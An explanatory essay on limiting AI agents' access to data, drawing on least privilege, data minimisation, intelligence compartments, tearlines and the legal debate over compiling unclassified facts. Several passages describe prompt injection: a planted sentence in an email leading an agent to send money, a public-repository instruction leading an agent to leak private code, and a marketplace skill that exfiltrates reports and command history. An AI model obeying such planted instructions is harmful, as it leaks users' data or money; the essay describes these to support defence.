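# How Much Information an Autonomous AI Agent Needs: Need-to-Know, Aggregation and Task-Scoped Access

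## What an agent can see, what it can do, and why it is usually given too much

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail search, a database query or a payment form. Companies and private users connect agents to their files, inboxes and accounts, and the easiest way to do this is to let the agent reach everything its user can reach. Most tasks need only a small part of that access. The agent can send the unneeded information to the wrong person, combine it in a way that reveals something nobody meant to disclose, or pass it to an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page the agent reads. Governments, programmers and legislators worked out rules for limiting access long before agents existed. Much current research tries to adapt those rules to agents while leaving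 them enough access to finish their work.

### How an agent works

A language model only turns text into more text, and a surrounding program makes it an agent. The program assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model can see at a given step: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and whatever has been added since. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a short structured line with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and gives the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done.

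Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file. To fulfill this single request, the agent has to search the user's mail, make several retrievals and write to disk.

A document that the agent opened at the second step is still in front of the model at the ninth, whether or not it turned out to matter. (Long-running systems do trim or summarise old material, but mostly to save space.)

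Information enters the context by four routes. The first is the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the user's own words. The second is retrieval, in which software converts the request into a list of numbers, finds the passages in a private collection whose numbers are closest, and pastes them in. A passage can therefore be included because it resembles the request, even if the task doesn't need it. The third is tools, which bring in messages, database rows and files. Files usually have no access rules of their own (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much*), so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. The fourth is memory, which is text the agent saved earlier. In a shared system, that text can later appear to a different user.

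With a plain chatbot, a company could protect private data by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that this is not enough for an agent, because sensitive details also appear in the queries it writes, the values it passes to tools and its working notes, well before there is an answer to filter.

### Booking a clinic appointment

Suppose an assistant is connected to its user's email, calendar, health records and bank account, and the user asks it to book a follow-up at a skin clinic next week.

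The agent searches the mail for the clinic's last letter. Eleven messages match, because the word "clinic" also occurs in an invoice from a fertility clinic and in a friend's account of an operation, and all eleven go into the context. It reads next week's calendar and finds two free afternoons, along with a job interview at a competitor. It opens the health record to get a referral number and receives the whole record. Then it fills in the clinic's booking form with a name, a date of birth, the referral number and a time, without ever using the bank account.

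| Connection | What the booking needs | What the agent can read | What else the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The clinic's last letter | Every message | Send and delete mail in the user's name |
| Calendar | Free hours next week | Every entry, with titles and guests | Add, move and cancel events |
| Health records | The referral number | Diagnoses, prescriptions, test results | Request repeat prescriptions |
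| Bank account | Nothing | Balances and past payments | Send money |

The two right-hand columns describe the agent's *authority*, the set of operations on resources that it can cause to happen. Reading is one such operation, but what the agent has already read is part of its context, not its authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines authority in nearly the same way, as pairs of an operation and a resource, including anything the agent can trigger indirectly through a credential or another service it can reach.

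An agent can keep information after losing the access that supplied it, and it can have authority over things it knows nothing about. If the user disconnects the health record as soon as the agent has the referral number, the agent has less authority, but the diagnoses remain in its context and may still turn up in the form's "reason for visit" box. The agent knows nothing about the user's finances, but it can still empty the bank account if one of those eleven emails contains a sentence that the model takes for an instruction. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.

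The clinic is invented, but the gap between the access its agent needs and the access it gets is realistic. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub, the code-hosting site, with an older type of access token. To summarize one project's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, limited to that project. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. They also cite a 2025 report by the firm Invariant Labs that describes an attack on this same arrangement, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

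### Three rules that sound alike

*Need-to-know* comes from the handling of state secrets. A security clearance certifies that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain grade. Under need-to-know, the person must also need the particular information for one of their duties. (Intelligence services add compartments, which are bodies of information that only people on a specific list may see.) An agent has no duties in this sense, so its access has to depend on its current task instead.

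The principle of *least privilege* comes from computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence and applies it to agents, taking "the job" to mean whatever the user has just asked for.

*Data minimisation* is a legal duty under Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Neighbouring clauses limit that organisation to its stated purpose and restrict how long it may keep the data.

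Need-to-know governs what someone learns, least privilege governs what a program can do, and data minimisation governs what an organisation does with data about people. A system can satisfy one and break another. If the clinic's assistant can only read the health record, which it needs to do to get the referral number, it satisfies least privilege by the usual count of permissions. But it still learns every diagnosis, which violates need-to-know. If it could instead send money but not see the account, it would satisfy need-to-know but violate least privilege.

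Data minimisation also applies to the clinic. A booking form that requires patients to name their employer for a ten-minute follow-up collects too much, however narrow the agent's permissions are. The GDPR does not cover a company's unreleased product plans unless they concern identifiable people, but an agent that reads them without a reason still breaks the other two rules.

### Why broad access is the default

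To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job is. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of purposes and can list the permissions it needs, and that a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no such code, only a request in plain language. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, it should be able to open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks it to summarise issue 745, it needs a different set of permissions, and nobody could have listed either set before the user made the requests.

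Agent permissions fixed at installation must cover every request a user might plausibly make, so they give the agent more access than nearly any single request needs.

Phones eventually moved from asking for permissions at installation to asking when an app first wants the camera or the location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why this works badly for agents. An app asks for a handful of things, but an agent booking a flight may request the user's name, date of birth, travel dates and card number within a minute. Approving each item can take about as much effort as booking the flight, and after a while users tend to approve everything unread. They also give a more basic reason for broad access: an agent can only use tools and data that are visible to it, so designers expose everything in case it proves useful. *How Agents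 Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examined five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tended to offer one alternative to constant requests, AI guardrails that users cannot always control.

Habit is another reason companies give agents too much access. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled long ago for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. The same paper argues that this choice is open again for agents, since their tasks arrive as text that software can process. In practice, companies mostly still give agents broad permissions. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the workflow grows to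 include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team adds write access wider than it intended and moves on.

Incentives favour giving agents too much access, because a missing permission stops the task at once and somebody complains, whereas an unneeded one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. An executive at the security vendor Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault,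 2026) reports a study by another vendor, Syskit, which found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

### How large the surplus is

Researchers measured surplus permissions long before AI agents. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from Android apps in 2011 to cloud accounts in 2024. Parkinson and colleagues open their paper with accounts that used 1% of their permissions and 447,000 GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which were over-privileged. Both findings are real, but neither measures quite what a reader would assume.

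The 1% figure comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) that draws on the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which recommends a Microsoft product for managing permissions. The report is based on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems, in which an "identity" may be a person, an app or a script. More than 60% of the identities had used no permissions in 90 days. More than half were "super admins", who held all of the roughly 40,000 available permissions. A super admin who used 400 different permissions in that period would still have used only 1% of them. The figure therefore reflects idle accounts and carelessly granted administrator rights, and we can infer little from it about an ordinary employee with an ordinary role.

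Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* puts the share of permissions used at 2%, out of 51,000 permissions across 209 million identities. The 51,000 must be the number of distinct permissions, so the 2% might be the share of its permissions that the average account uses, or the share of permission types that anyone uses. Reading the change from 1% to 2% as progress would be unwise.

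The 99.8% figure comes from a better source. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when, say, someone submits new code. GitHub at that time gave every workflow write access to its repository by default, and a developer could narrow this with one field in a configuration file. About 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had the field, and the other 99.8% did not. The study did not log which permissions the workflows used, and some of the 99.8% needed write access, since the sample leans towards workflows whose purpose includes changing the repository. The figure is therefore too high as an estimate of unneeded permission, but it is very good evidence that people leave defaults alone.

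Such percentages can be unreliable, as two conflicting accounts of a 2026 study show. Cyera, a data-security company, and Oso, which sells permission software, analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), 96 of every 100 workers do nothing in most applications, and the other four use 17% of their permissions. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), employees use 4% of their permissions. But if everyone holds roughly the same number of permissions, Cyera's figures imply that workers use about 0.7% of them overall, not 4%.

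Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of thing. A salesperson who is allowed to read 500 records and opens only one has therefore used 100% of that permission but 0.2% of the records. Any statistic that counts permissions this way will understate how much surplus information is within reach. For an agent that reads quickly and keeps what it reads in its context, this surplus information is a larger exposure than unused permissions.

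Figures for agents themselves are newer and scarcer. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises findings on software development from the security vendor BlueFlag. The average developer had not used 61% of the permissions granted to them, and coding assistants that work under a developer's account inherit all of its permissions. Agents operated under developer and service accounts, 68% of which had administrator rights. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

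The best academic measurement concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users download to teach an agent a new job. For SkillScope, Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, generated user requests that each skill should serve, and re-ran the skill with a suspect action removed. They counted an action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task succeeded without it. One skill was advertised as charting the user's hours of concentrated work, but its instructions also directed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history to transmit.

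The group confirmed at least one surplus action in 6,590 skills, just under 10%. This figure is lower than the vendors' numbers, but it counts surplus actions that skills carried out in testing, while BlueFlag counted the permissions attached to accounts. A skill that could read the whole disk but never did so is not among the 6,590. Neither study gives the share of its permissions that a working agent uses, which would be the equivalent of Microsoft's 1%.

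## How intelligence services divide information, and what the division costs

Intelligence services have tried for decades to stop trusted people from reading what their work does not require, mainly by dividing information into compartments, each with its own list of readers. American agencies publish many of their rules for this, including the steps for joining and leaving a list.

### Joining a compartment and leaving it

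The United States classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how badly their disclosure would hurt national security. Officials grant a person clearance up to one of those levels after a background investigation. *Access to Classified Information*, an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, separately requires a need-to-know. *A Guide to Understanding Information System Security Officer Responsibilities* (Lee, Flahavin and Lane, 1992) assigns the decision about that need to whoever has custody of the information, rather than to the person who wants it.

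The best-known compartments hold *sensitive compartmented information*, or SCI, for which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as intelligence that is about or comes from sources, methods or analytical processes and that has to stay inside formal access systems. A compartment can hold information at any classification level, although people sometimes mistake SCI for a level above Top Secret.

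The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) sets out how an employee gains access to a compartment. A security officer interviews the candidate. A senior intelligence official confirms that the job requires the information, because nobody has a need-to-know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position". An adjudication office decides whether the background investigation is good enough. The candidate then signs a nondisclosure statement that binds for life and receives an "indoctrination", a briefing on what information the compartment protects, how to handle that information and how to find out whether a colleague has also been admitted. The officer records the admission in a central database, and the entry is valid only if it names a security office that vouches for the continuing need.

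A document's header lists its compartments. In TOP SECRET//SI/TK, for example, SI means intercepted communications and TK means satellite collection, and a reader must be admitted to both.

When the person changes jobs or otherwise no longer needs access, the agency cancels it and debriefs them. In the debriefing, they read the criminal statutes on espionage, acknowledge that their duty of silence continues, and sign a form. For people who need SCI for one specific task, such as students or reservists on exercise, the manual caps access at 180 days and requires the record to include a date when access ends automatically. A reservist who needs SCI for a two-week tour should have access for only those two weeks.

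*Special access programs* apply the same idea more widely, for instance to a new weapon under development or a sensitive military operation. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) defines one as any program with controls beyond those normal for its classification level, such as a special list of people with a need-to-know. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist, so an official who could use their results may not know to ask for them.

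### The rule for reading a document

In the early 1970s the designers of military computers needed a version of all this that a machine could check. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave every user's process and every file a classification from an ordered list and a set of need-to-know categories. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, explains how the two parts work together: a reader needs a high enough clearance and, if a document belongs to several compartments, admission to all of them. Writing *L* for a level and *C* for a set of compartments, a reader *r* may see a document *d* only if

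*L(r) ≥ L(d)* and *C(d) ⊆ C(r)*

where ⊆ means that every compartment in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one.

Suppose an agency has two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and three compartments called SATELLITE, INTERCEPT and INFORMANT. Ana has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to SATELLITE and INTERCEPT. Ben has only a Secret clearance but belongs to all three compartments. Cleo has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to none.

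| Document | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, SATELLITE | Yes | Yes | No: not in SATELLITE |
| Top Secret, SATELLITE | Yes | No: level too low | No: not in SATELLITE |
| Secret, SATELLITE and INFORMANT | No: not in INFORMANT | Yes | No: in neither |
| Top Secret, no compartment | Yes | No: level too low | Yes |

Three compartments can combine in eight ways (counting none), so with two levels there are 16 possible labels. Ana and Ben can each read documents with eight of these labels, but only four are the same, so neither has strictly more access than the other. Cleo has a higher clearance than Ben but can read documents with only two of the labels.

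Now suppose somebody writes a memo that draws on the second and third documents in the table. It takes the higher level and both sets of compartments, which makes it Top Secret, SATELLITE and INFORMANT. Ana can read one of the sources and Ben can read the other, but neither of them can read the memo. (Sometimes a combination deserves a higher level than any of its parts, which the rule does not capture.)

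Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Landwehr distinguishes these mandatory controls from discretionary ones, which require the holder of a document to judge whether a properly cleared colleague needs it. A computer can enforce the mandatory controls exactly, but the discretionary ones depend on someone knowing what the colleague is working on.

### Writing a version for everyone else

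If Ben's Secret document contains an informant's warning that a port will be attacked on Friday, the port's police need to know about the warning but not the informant. American agencies use a *tearline* for this, a passage that gives the substance of a report without the details that would expose how the agency got it. For the port, it might read: "An attack on the port is planned for Friday. The source is potentially credible."

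ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012) turned this practice into detailed obligations. As a rule, intelligence reports containing threat information must include a tearline. Its text must agree with the original in facts and judgements and should suit "the broadest possible readership". It may omit anything that identifies a source, as well as SCI, covert action and a few other categories. A recipient who needs more can request another version, stating who will use it and for what, and may propose wording, subject to the originating agency's approval. Routine requests generally get an answer within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours. An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to its head.

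A tearline reduces the information in a document, whereas a compartment can only admit or exclude a reader. Somebody has to decide how much to remove, which Landwehr calls the sanitisation problem, and the directive leaves that decision to people who know the source. A detail that seems harmless, such as the time of a meeting, can identify an informant if only four people attended.

### Four ways to run a shared computer

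Some of this was easier with paper documents. Landwehr points out that a program that displays a document can secretly copy it to the person who wrote the program, which a safe cannot do. He also describes a "browsing problem", in which a user can quietly look through everything at or below their clearance unless the computer strictly enforces need-to-know. Someone who went through a whole safe in an office would be much more likely to attract attention.

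The Pentagon responded by approving each computer for one of four *security modes*, depending on how much of its contents its users had permission to see. The definitions below follow Lee and colleagues. "Formal approval" means documented permission from the owner of a category of information, such as a compartment.

| Mode | Are all users cleared for everything? | Do all have formal approval for everything? | Do all need to know everything? | What the machine must control |
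|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing further |
| System high | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Access by need-to-know |
| Partitioned | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Access by need-to-know and level |
| Multilevel | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Access by need-to-know, formal approval and level |

(The vocabulary is dated. ODNI's *ICD 503* replaced the intelligence agencies' older computer rules with a general process of risk management.)

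An AI agent with one broad credential resembles a system-high machine. The user is entitled to see everything the credential opens, but the current task needs only a little of it. Under the 1988 Department of Defense directive, if a machine marked its own output without strong enough safeguards, staff had to protect all the output at the highest classification of anything the machine handled until an authorised person had reviewed it and confirmed the marking.

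A language model has no such safeguards. Anything it writes may depend on anything in its context, and it can't reliably mark which sentence came from which source. By the Pentagon's standard, everything the clinic-booking assistant sends would be as sensitive as the user's full health record, including the booking form and even a message to a friend about lunch written in the same session (the period during which the agent keeps one context). Without a log of what the agent has read, the user would have to assume that it has read everything it could, including the bank statements. Reviewing every message would be safe, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

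An agent has weaker controls than a system-high machine in one respect. The machine still has to separate its users by need-to-know, for example with a list of permitted readers for each file, but an agent has no such divisions inside its context. It therefore has the technical controls of dedicated mode without meeting the condition that makes them acceptable, which is that everyone involved needs all the information.

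The 1988 directive also describes "periods processing", in which a machine handles one kind of material at a time. Before it starts on another kind, the operators disconnect it from outside networks and purge its memory. The equivalent for an agent is to end the session between tasks, so that it writes the lunch message in a context that never contained the health record.

### What the walls cost

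The direct cost is large but hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) puts federal spending on classification at $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009. That figure is based on the agencies' own unaudited estimates and leaves out the CIA, the National Security Agency and four other intelligence bodies. It also covers the whole classification system, so it doesn't show how much was spent on compartments.

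The more serious harm occurs when information does not reach the person who could have used it. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, had an American visa. Nobody put him on the watchlist until late August 2001, when he was already in the country. Three weeks later he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In cases like this one, compartments and a legal "wall" between intelligence work and criminal investigations were both obstacles to sharing information.

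In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission blamed a "need-to-know" culture and called for a "need-to-share" culture instead. It argued in part that officials risked punishment for giving information to the wrong person, but nobody was punished for failing to share it. For AI agents, the incentives are the opposite and favour too much access.

The Commission also saw a problem with sharing information only on request. An analyst cannot request a report without some clue that it exists, and a custodian may not realise that a stray fact matters to a case in another agency. The Commission therefore proposed that agencies separate the facts from the sources and methods when they first write a report, and circulate the most shareable version that is still meaningful. Readers could then query further. Access rules would apply to each request, and a log would record who had seen what. Agencies would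 keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, and would control access to individual data instead of to the whole network.

Much of this became policy. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the intelligence reform act of 2004 ordered the creation of what became known as the Information Sharing Environment, for information about terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) linked the tearline directive to the same act. ODNI's *Electronic Reading Room* lists a 2007 policy memorandum titled "Responsibility to Provide", which puts the burden on whoever holds the information. In October 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, partly to promote sharing between agencies and with state and local authorities.

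### Manning, Teixeira and the argument over sharing

By then the policy of sharing more was already in trouble. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied more than 600,000 war documents and diplomatic cables from classified networks, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and given them to WikiLeaks. Manning's job was to analyse threats around Baghdad, but she could read reports from embassies all over the world because the State Department had put its cables on a military network under that policy. After the leak the department disconnected its cable database from the network.

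Jack Teixeira, an airman at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, had a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information because of the computer systems he maintained. He used it to read intelligence about the war in Ukraine and other subjects, and posted some of it to a chat group on Discord. The documents became widely known in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it properly.

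Those who favour tighter compartments see these cases as the result of giving cleared people access without checking whether they need the information. Landwehr's basic reason, given in his survey, is that a secret is easier to control when fewer people know it. A network with hundreds of thousands of cleared users is bound to include a few who will abuse their access, and one of them can take almost everything.

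The Commission's defenders reply that neither leak followed from the kind of sharing it proposed. Manning browsed a system that checked the user's clearance but not the user's task, a problem Landwehr had described in 1981. Controls on individual files could have kept the cables available to the analysts who needed them, so the defenders have the stronger argument about Manning. Teixeira is a harder case for them, because an audit trail is useful only if somebody acts on it, and he kept his access even after people noticed what he was doing.

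Neither side can fully weigh the benefits of wider sharing against the harms. Leaked documents can be counted, but nobody knows how many attacks wider sharing has prevented, or how many would succeed if agencies returned to strict compartments. Some proposals seek a compromise. For example, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, suggested that agencies ration access with tokens representing risk.

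The rules that followed Manning's leak keep parts of both positions. Under the 2013 ODNI directive, agencies must enforce need-to-know, but they must also apply their protections in a way that "facilitates responsible sharing". They may disclose information to people without clearance if there is an imminent threat to life and too little time, generally under 12 hours, to use the normal channels. The agency must then limit the information, the number of recipients and the duration, and report the disclosure within 24 hours if the emergency allows.

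### What carries over to agents

Formal admission carries over well to AI agents. The owner of the data, or software acting on the owner's rules, can decide whether a task needs a particular source, record the decision and set a time when access ends. But the process used for people is too slow for agents. The Department of Defense manual advises against nominating anyone who will spend less than a year in the job after admission, because each case requires an investigation and a lot of paperwork. An agent's task may last four minutes, so software has to make the need-to-know decision, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

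Release versions are also useful for AI agents. The clinic's assistant does not need access to the health record if the record system can send it a tearline containing only the referral number. This is easy when the number has its own database field, but much harder when the useful fact is in a doctor's letter, where removing the patient's name may still leave a rare diagnosis that identifies them.

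Information can be removed more completely from an agent than from a person. A debriefed officer still remembers the secrets, which is why the nondisclosure statement lasts for life and the government keeps the signed original for at least 70 years or until the signer dies. An operator can restart an agent with an empty context, so that nothing carries over from the old session, but only if the operator also deals with other places the information may have gone, such as the agent's saved memory, its logs and any files it wrote.

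Developers can test a model before they deploy it, but this is a weaker check than a security clearance. Clearance investigators examine years of a person's conduct because they expect character to be fairly stable. A planted instruction in one email may change what a model does a minute later, so a good record is weaker evidence of how the model will behave on its next task.

Deterrence does not carry over to AI agents. Debriefings partly serve to remind people that they can go to prison. That threat did not stop Manning, who received a 35-year sentence that was later commuted, or Teixeira, who received 15 years, but it presumably restrains many others with the same access. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, so the limits on its access have to work without deterrence.

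## When harmless facts become secret together: the argument in classification law

Under Bell and LaPadula's labelling rule, a memo that draws only on unclassified documents stays unclassified, whatever it reveals. But harmless items can expose something sensitive when read together, which security specialists call the *mosaic effect*. American law lets officials classify a collection for this reason, and lawyers and classification officers have argued about it for decades. Their argument matters for AI agents because much of an agent's work is gathering scattered items into one context.

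### The rule and how officials apply it

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials, under section 1.7(e), to classify a compilation of existing unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the order's standards for classification. To meet those standards, the relationship must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, it stays unclassified.

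Suppose the kitchen at an army base doubles its order of field rations, the garage reserves every truck for one Monday, and a notice on the staff website cancels leave. None of these facts is secret. Together they suggest that a unit is about to deploy, which is a military plan. The additional relationship is that all three concern the same unit in the same week.

The order is still in force. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, treats it as the governing text. The federal regulation that implements it, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still cited the order as its authority in July 2026.

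That regulation depends on a distinction between *original* and *derivative* classification decisions. A few senior officials make original decisions, which establish that something is secret. Everyone else makes derivative ones by applying those decisions to new documents, often using a written guide. An employee who finds that a compilation is secret may mark it only if existing guidance covers it. If the compilation reveals something new, the employee has to refer it to an official with original authority. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires those officials to include their decisions about compilations in the guides.

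No classification guide can list every combination. Twenty unclassified facts can form more than a million different sets of two or more. In 2017, the last year with government-wide data, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply existing guidance, according to Harper. The first person to handle an unforeseen combination is therefore likely to be someone who can only apply the guide, and that person has to notice that the facts together reveal something.

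*Methodology for Determining Appropriateness of an Original Classification Decision*, a checklist for reviewing such decisions, dates from the previous executive order, which had much the same rule. Reviewers must ask whether the compilation reveals an additional relationship that deserves classification, whether an authorised official made that decision, and whether the separate items already reveal the relationship. The document ends with an optimistic note that "a simple document review", with follow-up questions if necessary, can settle everything on the list. The paperwork can show who signed the decision, but not what an outsider could work out from the pieces.

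### How judges came to accept the argument

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had promised in writing to keep the agency's secrets and then set out to write about the agency. The government asked for an order requiring him to submit his manuscripts for review, and in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) a federal appeals court largely agreed. The court also held that judges should not decide whether the CIA had classified a fact correctly, because a judge sees one item and "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone who knows the surrounding facts. The dispute concerned information that was already classified, so the court was describing the limits of judges' knowledge and had not yet ruled on collections of harmless items.

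In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages. The government refused to confirm or deny whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. Another appeals court accepted that even a yes or no could help a foreign intelligence service identify which channels the agency was monitoring. It called modern intelligence gathering "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. Without confirmation from the government, the protesters could not prove that their messages had been intercepted.

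The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that included drugging people without their knowledge. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names as "intelligence sources", and the names of universities because an observer who knew the university might identify the researcher. The decision rested on the National Security Act of 1947 rather than the classification order, so the mosaic argument could now also protect unclassified information.

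*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), described by Quist (1991) in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, is the closest of these cases to the rule in section 1.7(e). A newspaper reporter requested four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units, 672 in all. An Army regulation explicitly treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army argued that the full set would reveal its combat potential. A trial judge ordered the release, pointing out that 168 people could each ask for one unit's ratings. The Army answered that it would have noticed such a scheme early and refused the requests.

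The appeals court sided with the Army, relying on statements from three generals and on the deference courts usually give an agency's reading of its own regulations. By then the Army had changed the regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, which weakens its claim that only the full set was dangerous.

Defendants have since used the same argument against the government. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had followed a suspect's car by satellite for four weeks. Anyone on the street could have seen any one of the trips, but the court held that the whole month's movements revealed far more than the trips did separately, and that the police had therefore conducted a search under the Constitution. It cited *Sims* for the comparison. (The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on narrower grounds.)

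### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought that classifying a compilation of unclassified facts was nearly always a mistake. He started from the profession's *keystone principle*, stated in the department's guides as a rule that officials must not divide a secret so that all of its components, including the context, are unclassified.

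Quist compares a secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the whole picture is secret, at least one key piece has to be secret too, or anyone could collect the pieces and see the picture. He therefore argues that if every piece really is unclassified, the assembled picture can't be secret. When a set of apparently harmless documents reveals a secret, someone should have classified at least one of them earlier.

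The argument depends on separating three things that people tend to call compilations.

| Quist's term | Where any new meaning comes from | Example | Quist's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Nowhere: a clerk arranges existing facts | Road distances between towns, copied from public maps | Don't classify it if all the facts are unclassified |
| Association | The context in which the items appear | Ordinary technical data that someone links to a secret programme | Classify whatever shows the link |
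| Compilation with value added | An expert who selects or assesses the facts | A handbook or review article that picks out the reliable measurements | Classify it if the expert's contribution is secret, alone or beside the facts |

Quist defends his rule by arguing that an adversary can collect unclassified facts without help, so classifying the government's own list costs money and protects little. He adds that staff lose respect for a system that stamps "Secret" on things anyone can look up. He also notes that the order in force in 1991 covered only information under government control, and argues that an agency that leaves documents unlocked and unmarked isn't controlling them in that sense.

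Quist also finds support in commercial law. A combination of ordinary workshop practices is a trade secret only if they are combined in a unique way. Copyright protects a compiler's selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves. In both fields, most courts do not grant protection for labour alone. Quist therefore rejects classifying a compilation just because an adversary would need a long time to assemble it. He concedes that officials sometimes classify scientific data for that reason, but argues that producing such data requires expertise that compiling a list does not.

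Two years earlier, in a privacy case, the Supreme Court had given more weight to the labour of compiling information. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's record of a businessman's arrests and convictions, compiled from police and court files that were mostly public. The Court let the FBI withhold it, partly because searching courthouses across the country is much harder than asking one office. Protection that depends on this difficulty weakens as searching gets easier, and an agent that can check a thousand files in a few minutes removes much of it.

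### Do zeros always add up to zero?

Quist also offers an argument from arithmetic. Suppose releasing one Confidential item causes damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale, one Secret item 100, and one Top Secret item 10,000. Releasing an unclassified item causes zero damage, by definition. The total damage from any number of unclassified items is therefore also zero, so there is no reason to classify them together.

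Write *D(S)* for the damage that follows if an adversary obtains every item in a set *S*. For two items A and B, the argument is that

*D(A) = 0* and *D(B) = 0*, so *D(A and B together) = D(A) + D(B) = 0*.

The middle step assumes that an item does the same damage whatever else the adversary has. Quist doesn't defend this assumption, and it is false. Suppose the code to a safe is 7391. Someone writes four random digits, 2855, on a slip of paper. They then add each random digit to the matching digit of the code, drop the tens, and write the result, 9146, on a second slip. Either slip alone tells a thief nothing about the code, since all 10,000 codes are still equally likely. With both, the thief can subtract the random digits from the sums, adding ten wherever the result is negative, and open the safe. Here *D(A)* and *D(B)* are zero, and *D(A and B together)* is the value of the safe's contents.

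The slips also show that the keystone principle is sound only as an instruction. The Department of Energy's guides forbid officials to split a secret into harmless parts, a rule that would be unnecessary if such a split were impossible. But Quist restates the rule as a fact, that a secret "cannot be completely subdivided" in this way, and his conclusion about compilations depends on that claim.

Quist could reply that the slips are an association and that the owner should have locked one of them away. That would be good advice, but it would make his rule almost empty. If every case in which items interact belongs to another category, his rule covers only compilations in which nothing interacts, where zeros do sum to zero.

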